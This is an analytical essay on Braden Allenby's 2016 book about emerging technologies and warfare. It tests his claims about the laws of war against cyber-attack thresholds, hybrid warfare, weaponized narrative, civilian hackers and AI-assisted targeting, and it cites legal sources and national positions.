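# Braden Allenby's Future Conflict and Emerging Technologies (2016)

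## What the book is and which rules of war it questions

*Future Conflict & Emerging Technologies* is a book about how new technologies affect war, strategy and the institutions that manage both. Braden R. Allenby, who wrote it, is a professor of engineering, ethics and law at Arizona State University. The university's Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO) published the book in September 2016 in a series called "The Rightful Place of Science", and pitched it to general readers as a "concise and readable introduction". The bookseller Blackwell's lists it at 102 pages (*The Rightful Place of Science*, 2016).

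The publisher's page, CSPO's *The Rightful Place of Science* (2016), lists four cases: Russia's invasion of Ukraine (in 2016 this meant Crimea and the Donbas), the "durable disorder" of the new Middle East, cyber conflict, and autonomous lethal robots. A longer announcement, CSPO's *The Future of Conflict*, connects them with the general claim that adversaries now compete in cultural, economic and political arenas as well as military ones, and that terrorist groups and corporations have tools only governments used to have.

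Allenby was an engineer officer in the US Army from 1972 to 1975, during the last years of the Vietnam War. He then trained as a lawyer, an economist and an environmental scientist, and worked for the telephone company AT&T before he moved to Arizona in 2004. His biography in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also lists two years at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and a fellowship at the US Naval Academy in 2009–2010. He co-wrote *The Techno-Human Condition* (2011) and edited the collection *The Applied Ethics of Emerging Military and Security Technologies* (2015). In ASU Now's *Wrestling with the ethical implications of unleashing powerful new technologies*, he said that the collection's contributors sometimes contradict one another. He also told the interviewer that military technologies almost inevitably spread into civil society. This is how a systems engineer looks at weapons,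 and it explains why he spends so little time on any single one.

Public evidence of what the 2016 book contains is limited to CSPO's descriptions, three endorsements, and an interview Allenby gave to the student newspaper, The State Press' *ASU professor explores the technological future of military conflict*. The detailed argument about law comes from his other work: a 2012 essay with Carolyn Mattick, lecture slides from 2013, and a 2014 journal article. The book very probably draws on these, but a claim that appears only in the essay can be attributed only to the essay.

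The book seems to have no independent reviews. The published praise came from three endorsers, two of whom had professional ties to Allenby or to a place where he had worked. They were George Lucas, an emeritus professor at the Naval Academy, who called the book "terse, intense, and uncompromising"; James Hennessy, a former head of ING Mutual Funds; and Joel Garreau, a colleague at Arizona State who wrote with Allenby the following year. CSPO also held a seminar in Washington in December 2016 with Allenby and the national security reporter Sharon Weinberger. The announcement, CSPO's *Future Conflict & Emerging Technologies* (2016), describes familiar institutions as "questionable, if not obsolete", which is slightly more cautious than the book's blurb, which calls them obsolete.

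### The laws of war

The laws of war are the treaties and customs that govern when states may use force (*jus ad bellum*) and how they may fight (*jus in bello*).

*Jus ad bellum* is the law on resorting to force. Until the end of the First World War, states could lawfully go to war to settle a dispute, according to ICRC (2017), a short history by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva organisation that promotes and helps develop the laws of war. States tried to outlaw the practice in the League of Nations Covenant of 1919 and the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, and the United Nations Charter of 1945 set the present rule that states may not use force against one another. ICRC's *What is International Humanitarian Law?* gives the two exceptions: the UN Security Council may authorise force, and a state may defend itself against an *armed attack*.

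That second phrase matters because many hostile acts fall short of an armed attack. A state that discovers a foreign spy ring can expel diplomats, impose sanctions and protest, but it can't justify bombing the other state's capital as self-defence.

*Jus in bello*, the law on conduct, begins once fighting has started, and it applies equally to both sides. A soldier in an invading army has the same duties and protections as a soldier defending against the invasion. This strikes many people as perverse. The ICRC's answer is practical: every party to a war claims to be the victim of aggression, so rules that bound only the aggressor would in practice bind nobody. (The ICRC calls this part "international humanitarian law". Many lawyers use "law of armed conflict" for this part alone, while Allenby uses "laws of war" for both.)

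Two rules of conduct matter most for Allenby's argument:

- *Distinction*: fighters may target combatants and military objects, and may not target civilians. PHAP's *International humanitarian law (IHL)/Law of Armed Conflict (LOAC)* treats this as the norm from which other rules follow, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks.
- *Proportionality*: an attack on a lawful target becomes unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander may bomb an ammunition depot knowing that a civilian night watchman will probably die. The same commander may not flatten a full apartment block to kill one sentry on the roof.

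Distinction therefore forbids aiming at civilians but does not guarantee that they will survive. In his lecture slides *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War*, Allenby (2013) points out an odd result of this rule. Soldiers may accept that civilians will die as a side effect of a lawful strike, but they may not aim a non-lethal weapon at those civilians to save them. He thinks this fits badly with counterinsurgency, where troops spend much of their time on work closer to policing.

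Allenby's slides tend to mix law with moral philosophy, so they need some care as a guide to the law. Under *jus ad bellum* he lists right intention, last resort and probability of success, which come from the just-war tradition in moral philosophy. The UN Charter contains no such checklist. He does note that one idea, that a country facing catastrophe may set aside the rules of conduct, is not written anywhere in international law. The distinction matters because a technology can disrupt a moral tradition without disrupting a treaty, or the reverse.

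### The argument of 2012

Allenby and Mattick, then a doctoral student in engineering at Arizona State, published "Why We Need New 'Rules of War'" in the online magazine Slate in November 2012. Gulf News also ran a lightly edited version, titled *Modern wars don't play by the old rules*. They begin by listing alarming devices (drones, killer robots, drugs that dull a soldier's sense of risk, insect-sized spies) and then complain that people argue about them one at a time. They argue that people therefore overlook the accelerating rate of change across all of technology at once, and its effect on rules that developed over centuries to limit the harm of war.

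The essay mostly takes for granted that the acceleration will continue, but Allenby gives reasons in the slides. Armed forces want to project power without losing soldiers, and they replace people with machines as labour gets scarcer. They can't know which technology will prove decisive, so they have to prepare against all of them. Human attention has become the slowest component in systems full of fast information, which creates demand for augmented cognition (systems that take over part of a soldier's perception or judgement). Armed forces don't consider the harm to civil society when deciding what to buy. Allenby concludes that "just say no" fails as a policy.

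This argument is a persuasive account of why armies keep buying weapons, but it is too strong as a law of history. States banned blinding laser weapons in a 1995 protocol, and many banned anti-personnel mines two years later.

The essay centres on a list of assumptions behind the laws of war. Allenby and Mattick don't number them and give many examples in quick succession, but most of their argument depends on four.

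The first is that states do the fighting. Allenby and Mattick point to religious extremists and other groups that operate across borders, and note that governments are losing their monopoly on military technology. They claim that the laws cover when a country may respond to another country but "say nothing" about how to respond to terrorist networks.

That is an overstatement. Wars between states are much more heavily regulated than other armed conflicts, as the aid organisation Diakonia notes in its guide to the subject, but the others are regulated too. An article common to all four Geneva Conventions of 1949 sets minimum rules for conflicts that are not between states, and it binds rebels as well as governments. The UN Charter's clause on self-defence refers to an armed attack against a member state without specifying who the attacker must be, and lawyers have argued for decades over whether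 a terrorist group can count as the attacker.

Allenby's article *Are new technologies undermining the laws of war?* (2014) adds historical support for this point. He writes that gunpowder and cannon favored larger powers and so encouraged the rise of nation-states. If expensive weapons helped make the state the normal unit of war, cheap ones might help reverse that. This argument is better than the one about what the law leaves out, because it doesn't depend on any particular gap in the treaties.

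The second assumption is that battlefields have borders. Allenby and Mattick think the laws tie combatant status to a physical place, and they imagine a drone tracking down a terrorist in Peru while its operator sits in Nevada. Allenby made the point again when the book came out, telling The State Press that terrorists can strike anywhere, so the idea of confining lethal force to one area "might be obsolete".

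Third, the laws treat everyone as either a combatant or a noncombatant. The essay's evidence against this is more about institutions than technology. The US military, an intelligence agency and private contractors may all help operate drones, and while the military works under codified laws and strict rules of engagement, intelligence agencies follow quite different standards. Cyberattacks may come from groups that a government half-controls or merely tolerates, and the essay's example is Nashi, a pro-Putin youth organisation. Allenby and Mattick compare such groups to privateers, the private ships that governments once licensed to raid enemy trade. The comparison is good, but it slightly weakens their argument, because European powers agreed to abolish privateering by treaty in 1856, so the laws of war have dealt with at least one earlier blurring of public and private force.

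The last assumption is that people can recognise an attack. Suppose a state hides destructive software in a rival's networks but never activates it. Has it attacked, and may the rival respond with force? Allenby put nearly the same question to The State Press in 2016, with the American financial system as the target. The question reflects his and Mattick's broader worry that the line between war and peace is eroding.

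The 2016 sources support three of these four as themes of the book. The publisher's announcement covers the decline of the state's monopoly, and the interview covers borders and attacks. The evidence for the fourth, the collapse of the line between combatant and civilian, comes from the earlier essay and slides.

### How strong the claim is

Allenby and Mattick concede that the established laws of war have not "suddenly become completely inapplicable", since some future wars will be traditional contests between states. That concession matters more now, because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 set two national armies against each other along a front line, with drones overhead.

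They then say that change has made virtually all of the assumptions "at least potentially contingent". This is a modest claim, since an assumption can be contingent and still hold nearly all the time. A few sentences later, however, they call the whole international regime "already obsolete". These claims can't both be the thesis. In the slides, six months after the essay, Allenby settled on a position between the two, that the laws are "not entirely obsolete" but "already partial and incomplete". This is the version worth testing, though it is harder to refute because almost any body of law is partial and incomplete.

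When an assumption behind a rule fails, the rule may give no answer, give a bad answer, or keep working well for reasons its drafters never thought of. Showing that the world has changed doesn't establish which of these has happened, and the essay also leaves out that step. *Technological change and the evolution of the law of war* (2016), a legal essay that cites both the 2012 and the 2014 pieces, makes a related complaint that international lawyers keep asking whether existing law can cope with new technology but rarely look at how the law developed through earlier technological change, or in spite of it. Allenby and Mattick stress that the old doctrines date from simpler conditions, but those doctrines have been through machine guns, submarines, bombers and nuclear weapons, and a reader would want to know how well they worked.

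Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) replied within weeks that existing humanitarian law "always applies to new weapons", even when no treaty mentions the weapon by name (reproduced in Wittes, 2012, *The ICRC and Slate*). He acknowledged that cyber warfare, drones and autonomous weapons raise questions about whether the law is clear enough or needs elaborating.

The two sides agree more than their headlines suggest. Both think the old law still governs a good deal and that some of it needs work. But Davison was asking whether the law covers a new weapon, while Allenby and Mattick were asking about the situation in which someone uses it. The law on conduct applies only during an armed conflict, so the assurance that it always applies to new weapons helps only once it is clear that an armed conflict exists. That is usually obvious with a missile strike, but not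 with dormant code in a bank's computers, and Davison does not say in the reply who decides, or how.

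## When does hostility become war?

Allenby's case that the line between war and peace is eroding runs through several essays, talks and an interview, and he never sets it out in steps. Reconstructed from those pieces, it goes roughly like this:

1. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack.
2. Rivals can reach strategic goals through acts that each fall short of an armed attack.
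3. New technology makes those acts cheap, easy to deny and possible to keep up indefinitely.
4. So a government can no longer rely on the legal line to tell whether another state is coercing it.

The conclusion is less damaging than it sounds, because the line limits when states may start shooting and nobody designed it to detect coercion. In 1945 the states drafting the Charter considered a proposal to count economic coercion as force and rejected it. To criticize the law on the basis of step 4, Allenby must also assume that a country under pressure below the line can't defend itself properly without force. Much of the disagreement is about that assumption.

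### Two texts and an explanation

For step 2, Allenby relies on two texts by military officers. One is *Unrestricted Warfare* (1999), by Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui of China's People's Liberation Army. They argue that war now means compelling an enemy by all available means, lethal or not, military or not. Allenby (2014), in *Dual Use Dilemmas in Emerging Technology Assessment*, quotes their prediction that "all the boundaries lying between the two worlds of war and non-war" will disappear.

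Qiao and Wang's examples appear in a later talk, Allenby (2016), in *Emerging Technologies and Geopolitical Conflict*: the Lockerbie airliner bombing, the bombings in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam, and the East Asian financial crisis. The crisis is an odd example to list with the bombings, which were deliberate attacks. It involved panicking lenders and currency speculators, and it takes some argument to call any of them attackers. Still, Qiao and Wang's idea of financial war as concealed and highly destructive is close to Allenby's own worry about the banks.

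The other text is a 2013 article by General Valery Gerasimov, chief of Russia's General Staff. It describes conflicts fought mainly through political, economic, informational and humanitarian measures, coordinated with local protest and concealed military action. Open force, often under the guise of peacekeeping, comes only at a certain stage, to secure final success. Western writers usually call this mixture hybrid warfare.

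Allenby explains both texts as adaptations to American strength. In *The paradox of dominance* (2015), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he argues that American dominance in conventional arms has forced competitors to look for other methods. He thinks these methods, combined with unpredictable technological change, are producing an arguably new form of war, which he calls "civilizational conflict". He adds that existing military doctrine is not obsolete but needs to fit within a broader framework for conflict between cultures. In the 2016 talk he goes further, claiming that Russian and Chinese doctrine both give conventional military activity a secondary role.

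If rivals do stay below the threshold because they would lose too much in an open attack, then American forces have deterred them, though Allenby doesn't draw this conclusion. That would make sabotage and hacking their second choice, and most governments would rather face those than an invasion.

Mark Galeotti, a specialist on Russia, published an English translation of the Russian text on his blog under a title that included the phrase "Gerasimov doctrine". The phrase spread through newspapers and official Western documents, but Galeotti (2018) took it back. He explained that he had wanted a snappy title and had written in the same post that "it certainly isn't a doctrine". Riddle's *Russia's armed forces under Gerasimov, the man without a doctrine* likewise says that no such doctrine exists.

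Galeotti explains in Berlin Policy Journal's *The Gerasimov Doctrine* that Gerasimov was describing what he saw as a new *Western* way of war. Russian officials saw the Arab Spring and the "colour revolutions" in former Soviet states as American campaigns of covert destabilisation.

Allenby quotes Gerasimov's article accurately, but he presents these methods as the resort of countries that can't match American arms, while Gerasimov thought the Americans were using them. Armies do copy what they believe their enemies are doing, so the article is still some evidence about Russian thinking, but it is poor evidence that countries turn to these methods because they are weaker. *Unrestricted Warfare* is also weak evidence, because a book by two officers doesn't establish a government's policy.

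Galeotti accepts that Russia uses propaganda, threats and untraceable money against the West, but he thinks the effort is opportunistic and often contradictory, with no grand plan. His account of what Gerasimov wrote is more reliable than his judgment of what Russia would do. He wrote that the Kremlin was risk-averse and showed "no signs of further territorial ambition", which the 2022 invasion of Ukraine proved badly wrong.

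### The software bomb

Allenby imagined software hidden in the American financial system that could destroy much of the data behind its transactions. Speaking to The State Press, he asked, "At what point does that become an attack?"

Lawyers have fairly developed answers on some of those points. Much of this work comes from *Tallinn Manual 2.0* and its 2013 predecessor, which set out how groups of experts think international law applies to cyber operations but are not legally binding. To decide whether a cyber operation is an armed attack, lawyers using the manual's "scale and effects" test compare its consequences with those of a conventional attack, and the use of a computer as the weapon makes no difference.

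The phrase comes from a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice on the covert American war against Nicaragua. The court held that arming and training rebels was a use of force, while only funding them was unlawful intervention. Only the gravest uses of force counted as armed attacks. The law therefore distinguished levels of hostility short of war well before logic bombs became a concern. The United States rejects the distinction between a use of force and an armed attack. According to CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, a collection of national positions kept by a cyber defence centre in Tallinn, it holds that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence.

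A state facing hostility short of an armed attack may lawfully respond with sanctions, expulsions, or blocks on internet traffic; Estonian banks cut off some Russian internet addresses during the cyberattacks of 2007. If the other state has broken international law, the victim may also take *countermeasures*, which means breaking an obligation in return, without using force, to make the other state stop. In a grave emergency, if it has no other way to protect itself, it may plead necessity and, for instance, shut down computer systems that serve other countries.

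**Planting the code** is not an armed attack. From the outside it looks like espionage, which international law doesn't prohibit as such. The manual's experts thought that breaking passwords and firewalls is not by itself unlawful intervention either. It may still violate the target's sovereignty, which CCDCOE's *Use of force* lists among the other rules relevant below the threshold, and a violation would allow countermeasures.

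The experts distinguished two kinds of dormant logic bomb. Planting code set to go off under conditions likely to occur can count as an imminent armed attack, and they compared it to laying naval mines in a shipping lane. Code triggered by a remote command only gives its owner a capability, like a missile in a silo. An attack becomes imminent once the owner has decided to use the code and the victim must act or lose the chance.

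But outsiders can rarely see such a decision. Governments also differ on how long a victim must wait. An Australian attorney-general asked in 2017 whether a state really has no right to act before the "split-second" in which an attack begins. Germany holds that striking a prospective attacker who has not yet initiated an attack is not lawful self-defence.

A more practical obstacle to using force at this stage is that self-defence has to be necessary, and a victim that has found the code can often remove it. If engineers can remove the code, an air strike on the people who planted it is unlawful, however much damage the code could have done. The hard cases are copies that nobody can find or safely remove, which are also the ones a government is least likely to know about.

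To decide whether an incident is an armed attack, the experts count all its reasonably foreseeable consequences. If someone sabotages a water treatment plant, the resulting illness counts as well as the broken equipment. If the only result is that card payments fail for an afternoon, there was no armed attack. Inside a financial network, there may be only seconds between the command and the damage. Once the damage is done, force is lawful only while it is still part of defending against the attack, for example because more waves are likely; otherwise it is retaliation.

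**Destroying the data.** This is where the law runs out. The records are gone, but nobody is dead and every building is standing. The experts considered a similar case, a cyber operation that crashes the New York Stock Exchange, and could not agree. Some said financial loss is the wrong kind of damage, and others said an economic catastrophe is enough. The national positions that CCDCOE collects are just as divided:

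| Government | Could a cyber operation without deaths or physical damage be an armed attack? |
|---|---|
| France (2019) | Yes, if it causes considerable economic damage |
| Singapore (2021) | In limited circumstances, such as a long outage of critical infrastructure |
| Norway (2021) | Possibly, if it disables critical infrastructure; sabotage of banks may at least be a use of force |
| Finland (2020) | It requires death, injury or substantial material damage, but says financial collapse "merits further consideration" |
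| Netherlands (2019) | It says there is no international consensus |

The same act could entitle France to fight while Finland was still considering whether it justified fighting. The United States does not recognise a gap between force and armed attack, but this doesn't settle Allenby's case, because someone still has to decide whether wiping financial data is force.

Germany says that classifying a cyberattack as an armed attack is a political decision made within international law, which the victim must justify to the UN Security Council. The Netherlands adds that a state may not use force in self-defence without adequate proof of where the attack came from. Governments have been cautious, and France noted in 2019 that no state had yet classified a cyberattack on itself as an armed attack. This included Stuxnet, the malicious software discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian centrifuges,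 although some of the experts thought it qualified.

Step 2 of the argument depends on judging hostile acts one at a time, which lawyers don't always do. The experts agreed that related incidents by the same attacker can add up to an armed attack, and France and Singapore take the same view. This would help against a long series of destructive hacks, but much less against theft and propaganda, which may go on for years without ever resembling a bombing.

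### Weaponized narrative

In January 2017, Allenby and Joel Garreau applied the argument to a form of hostility much further below the threshold of war. Their Defense One article, *Weaponized Narrative Is the New Battlespace*, introduced the idea of *weaponized narrative*, in which one side spreads stories to undermine an opponent's "civilization, identity, and will" through confusion and social division. They wrote that, when done well, it "limits or even eliminates the need for armed force".

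The mechanism starts when people receive more information than they can handle and fall back on simple stories about who they are. They come to distrust anyone who doesn't share the story, so contrary facts stop getting through, and an outsider can then steer the group by feeding its anger. The outsider can exploit divisions that already exist, as Allenby (2017) says Russia did in Ukraine and the United States in *White Paper on Weaponized Narrative*.

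Allenby's later article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, "The Age of Weaponized Narrative, or, Where Have You Gone, Walter Cronkite?", narrows the term "weaponized narrative". It generally excludes advertising, and it excludes propaganda that a government aims at its own people. Allenby writes that weaponized narrative appeals to attackers because it is inexpensive, favours offence over defence, and carries little risk of a military response.

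Allenby is right about the last point. Propaganda is not unlawful in itself, although spreading false news on the eve of an election can be unlawful intervention if it is coercive. Michael Schmitt, who led the drafting of the Tallinn Manual, called the idea that Russian interference in the 2016 American election might be an armed attack "nonsense", according to CyberScoop's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 clarifies cyber rules in peace, conflict short of war*.

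Weaponized narrative would be a perfect example of step 2 if it works, but the evidence that it does is thin. The Defense One article cites Ukraine, Brexit, far-right and far-left communities in many countries, and the American election as cases that all combined domestic causes with "known or suspected" Russian involvement, which is a broad description. In Issues in Science and Technology, Allenby measures Russia's success by a small protest in Charlottesville, Virginia, in May 2017, where white supremacists chanted "Russia is our friend!", but the protest shows only that a few extremists liked Russia.

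Allenby also discusses Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that worked on Donald Trump's campaign. He acknowledges that experts disagree about whether the firm's targeting decided any votes, and calls this "beside the point" because the technology will soon be able to do so, if it can't already. But stories can replace armies only if they change outcomes, so the disagreement matters.

Allenby is more candid in the white paper, where he raises the possibility that America's present divisions are part of a long tradition and mentions the atrocity propaganda of the First World War. He answers that behavioural science, social media and artificial intelligence now make manipulation far easier. That's plausible, but it doesn't establish how much these tools achieve.

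A good reason not to count hostile stories as armed attacks, even when they do serious harm, is that a government can see a popular uprising as a foreign attack, as Gerasimov's article shows. If persuasion and support for protest counted as armed attacks, Russia would have had a legal case for using force against its neighbours. Allenby and Garreau don't propose such a rule. They want the United States to defend itself against weaponized narrative and to use it too.

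### After the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was clearly a war. Porter (2023), in *Out of the Shadows*, argues that it exposed a failure among experts who for two decades had expected wars to stay small, deniable and mostly about information. Russia bombed major cities, sent in about 100,000 ground troops and later called up 300,000 more men. At one stage it fired 20,000 to 30,000 artillery shells a day.

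Patrick Porter, a scholar of international security at the University of Birmingham, blames intellectual fashion and a neglect of politics. In his view, these experts assumed that the available tools determine the form a war takes, and forgot that states fight harder as the stakes rise. None of the three texts he examines in detail is by Allenby, but one is by Sean McFate, from whom Allenby took the phrase "durable disorder".

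Porter's criticism applies only partly to Allenby, who had accepted since 2012 that some wars would be traditional contests between states. Porter himself accepts that rivals pursue political goals by means short of war. The criticism does apply to the claim that conventional force had become secondary for Russia, and to the hope, or fear, that narrative could make an army unnecessary. Russia had years to influence Ukrainian opinion and still had to invade. Allenby might have noticed the problem earlier, since his main example of hybrid war already included major battles at Ilovaisk and Debaltseve by February 2015. Even the Gerasimov passage he liked to quote ends with the open use of force.

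Historians would add that covert warfare is not new. During the Cold War all sides used forces they did not acknowledge, in Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Oman among other places. Allenby concedes that much of the Cold War took place in "the Gray Zone", where states compete without conventional military operations. But he argues that large states now treat whole financial, cultural and political systems as battlefields, and have much better tools for doing so. His argument is stronger for computer networks than for propaganda, because a Cold War spy service could not threaten a country's bank records from another continent.

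Events in Europe in 2025 suggest that governments can recognise hostility short of war fairly easily but find it harder to answer. In September about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and Polish and allied aircraft shot several of them down. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty but did not invoke Article 5, the mutual-defence clause, which depends on an armed attack. Later that month drones closed Copenhagen airport for several hours and appeared over other Danish airports. Denmark's defence minister spoke of a hybrid attack, but the government did not say who had flown the drones. In November an explosion damaged the railway line between Warsaw and Lublin. Poland blamed Russian intelligence and ordered the closure of the last Russian consulate in the country, a lawful response but probably not one that would deter further sabotage.

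## Who is a combatant, and where is the battlefield?

Even when a war is clearly under way, soldiers have to work out whom and what they may attack. In his 2013 slides, Allenby poses the difficulties as questions, such as where the battlefield is when crews in Nevada fly the drones. Lawyers can answer most of these questions, but some of the answers allow attacks on people who probably don't know they can be targeted.

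### Four people

Civilians lose their protection from attack only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaties don't define that phrase, so the ICRC held five meetings, each with 40 to 50 experts, and then published its own reading, *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009). The guidance does not bind states, but lawyers commonly use it as a starting point.

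Under the guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it meets three conditions. First, it must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or to cause death, injury or destruction. Second, it must cause that harm in one step or be an integral part of an operation that does. Third, it must be intended to help one side against the other. A worker in a shell factory doesn't meet the second condition, because the work only builds up an army's capacity. One of several lookouts at an ambush does meet it, even if the ambush would have succeeded without that lookout.

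**The drone pilot.** A uniformed pilot in Nevada is a combatant without any of these tests. Apart from medics and chaplains, members of the regular armed forces are combatants whatever their job and wherever they sit. In a war between states, the pilot may lawfully fight, and the enemy may lawfully attack the pilot in Nevada, even after the shift ends, because a soldier becomes a civilian again only on leaving active duty. (An attack on the pilot's house would still have to be proportionate, given the family and the neighbours.)

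So the 2012 essay was wrong to say that the law ties combatant status to a physical battlefield. Distance also doesn't determine whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. In Melzer's example, someone who cooks for troops at the front contributes indirectly, while someone who launches a missile by remote control contributes directly.

**The intelligence officer or contractor.** Everyone integral to a drone strike, from the specialist flying the aircraft to the radio operator passing on orders, takes a direct part in hostilities. A contractor who joins in without the state's authority remains a civilian, and the enemy may attack that person only while he or she is taking part. But if the state gives a contractor or an intelligence officer a continuing combat role, that person has in effect joined its armed forces and is a lawful target throughout. Experts at the meetings supported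 this view by citing privateers, the precedent that Allenby and Mattick later used to suggest that the old categories were failing.

The rules on whom an enemy may attack are separate from the rules on whom it may put on trial. To qualify as prisoners of war, with immunity for lawful acts of war, members of irregular forces must, among other things, wear a recognisable sign and carry their arms openly. An officer in plain clothes may not qualify. Two people could fly the same aircraft on alternate shifts and both be lawful targets, but only the one in uniform could count on immunity after capture. This supports Allenby's complaint about institutional confusion, though the confusion comes from who employs the pilots and would also arise with a crewed aircraft.

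ICRC (2023) described groups of volunteer civilian hackers on both sides of the war in Ukraine, some with thousands of members in their online channels. The law of war does not forbid civilians to hack military targets, but those who do may lose their protection from attack, by missile as well as by computer, and their captors may prosecute them as criminals. Civilian hackers must also obey the rules that bind soldiers, such as the bans on attacking hospitals and on releasing malware that spreads indiscriminately.

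Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they are participating in hostilities, and this time limit fits hackers badly. Participation includes preparing for an attack and travelling to and from it, which makes sense for a farmer who fetches a rifle and walks to an ambush. But a hacker doesn't travel, and may finish the attack and regain protection before the other side has traced the connection.

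It's also unclear which hacks count as direct participation in hostilities. The 2009 guidance excludes interference with computer networks that has no military effect and causes no death, injury or destruction. The 2023 article says that cyberattacks on civilian targets can amount to direct participation, and it counts disabling an object as an attack. Someone who disables a bank's computers might therefore keep civilian protection under the 2009 guidance but lose it under the 2023 article.

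Many more civilians have phones than can hack, and in some recent conflicts governments have provided apps through which civilians can report military information (Geneva Academy, 2025). According to *From hackers to tech companies* (Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025), photographing enemy troops is not enough to make someone a target, but sending an army the information it needs for a particular strike can be. A soldier watching from across a field can't tell which of these a person is doing. In case of doubt the soldier must presume that the person is a protected civilian, which is hard to do when the soldier expects artillery fire to follow the photograph. Rodenhäuser and colleagues would prefer that governments keep civilians out of such work or properly enlist them.

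The rules on conflicts with armed groups, which Allenby and Mattick overlooked, also cover which members of a terrorist network a state may attack. If a state is in an armed conflict with an organised group, the group's armed forces are the people whose continuing job is to fight for it (in the guidance's term, those with a "continuous combat function"). The state may attack them at any time, even before their first operation. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists remain civilians unless they also fight.

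Not every court uses these categories. In 2006 the Israeli High Court classed members of independent Palestinian armed groups as civilians, but held that someone who has made a terrorist organisation a "home" stays a lawful target between attacks. Lawyers disagree about the label, but the two approaches often lead to the same result. The practical problem is proving who belongs to these groups, because they rarely use uniforms or identity cards.

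### Everywhere a battlefield

Allenby told The State Press that terrorists can strike anywhere, so limiting lethal force to a particular battle space may be obsolete. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a city such as Hamburg has police who can respond to a terrorist attack. Melzer notes that organised violence that doesn't amount to an armed conflict remains a matter for law enforcement, whether it is committed by terrorists, pirates or gangsters.

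The limit matters most to bystanders. The law of war allows a commander to attack a fighter while expecting some civilians to die, but police may generally kill only to stop an imminent threat to life, and they can't plan an operation around an acceptable number of bystander deaths. If the suspect in Peru from the 2012 essay is not part of an armed conflict, the drone's operator may not treat Peru as a battlefield. If he is, lawyers disagree about whether the law of war applies to him in a country at peace, and the United States would still need Peru's consent or a valid claim of self-defence.

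Allenby's remark was a fair description of what states were doing. The editorial in *New technologies and warfare* (2012), an issue of the International Review of the Red Cross, mentions drone strikes in Afghanistan, Pakistan and Yemen. It also warns that enemies who can't hit back at a distant operator will often attack civilians instead. A government that drops the limit for itself will find it hard to object when an opponent does the same.

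### When a tool becomes military

In his 2014 slides, Allenby argues that whether a technology is military now depends less on its design, as with a tank, than on its use, as with a hack. Armies used to buy purpose-built equipment from defence contractors, but they increasingly adopt advanced commercial products. Soldiers, spies, companies, aid organisations and terrorists can all fly the same type of drone, each under different rules. Allenby asks when such a drone counts as a military technology.

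Targeting law has long taken an object's use into account, much as Allenby does. A civilian object becomes a military objective if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A school with a command post inside can qualify. Allenby's point is a stronger objection to export controls, because regulators have to classify a product before anyone knows who will use it or what for.

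The rule about use protects civilians less when they share equipment with armies. On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A data centre may hold both military files and hospital records. If it qualifies as a military objective, the attacker must still take precautions and not cause excessive harm to civilians, including those who lose essential services. ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) recommends that states separate military from civilian systems where feasible. That would help, but it could make cloud computing more expensive, because prices are low largely because customers share machines.

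### Whose judgment?

Allenby's 2013 slides also list ways to alter the fighter. The laws of war assume a person who sees a situation, understands it, chooses what to do and can answer for the choice. Each technology below complicates part of that assumption. In the essay reprinted by Gulf News, Allenby and Mattick conceded that some of the technologies they discussed "may never come to fruition".

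| Technology | Assumption it disturbs | Where it stood in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that reduce empathy or trauma | Pity and the fear of remorse help to restrain soldiers | Doctors had tested drugs against traumatic memories, with mixed results; reducing empathy in combat was speculative |
| Magnetic stimulation of the brain to change moral judgment | The soldier's moral judgment is the soldier's own | Researchers had shifted volunteers' judgments slightly in the laboratory; military use was speculative |
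| Brain-computer control of weapons | A deliberate movement comes between a thought and a shot | Paralysed volunteers had moved robotic arms through implants; control of weapons was speculative |
| Augmented cognition | The person who decides has understood the evidence | Prototypes existed |
| Machines that choose targets | A person selects each target | Ships' guns could engage incoming missiles automatically; robots that hunted people were speculative |

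Legal duties still rest on people, whatever equipment or drugs they use. A soldier who shoots a prisoner after taking a drug has committed a crime, and so has a commander who ordered the shooting. However, the statute of the International Criminal Court excuses people too intoxicated to understand or control what they do, unless they chose to become intoxicated, so a soldier who took the drug under orders might have a defence. Dulled empathy alone would hardly be enough, since the soldier would still know what a prisoner is.

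With a brain-controlled weapon, a court would have to establish whether the soldier decided to fire or the software misread a passing impulse. An autonomous weapon is not a combatant, and the people who deploy it remain responsible for using it lawfully. But that principle doesn't settle which people are responsible for an illegal attack by a robot. The 2012 editorial in International Review of the Red Cross raised this question, along with whether a technical failure clears the robot's operator.

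Of the technologies Allenby discussed, augmented cognition has moved furthest from speculation to use. He described it as an explicit shift of thinking from people to "technology networks", and thought it might reduce civilian deaths. In early 2026, according to press reports cited in ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), American forces used AI systems to help identify, locate and rank about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many people were presumably working in parallel, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given target. But it does lend credibility to ICT4Peace's worry that humans remain "formally involved" while exercising less and less of the judgment the law requires.

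Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026), a legal analysis by Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon, describes the software. The main American system is Maven, made by Palantir. Palantir says that Maven does not make lethal decisions and that people choose and approve the targets. Palantir's chief executive has confirmed that Claude, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic that office workers also use, runs inside the company's systems in the Iran war. This is a clear example of Allenby's point about use and design.

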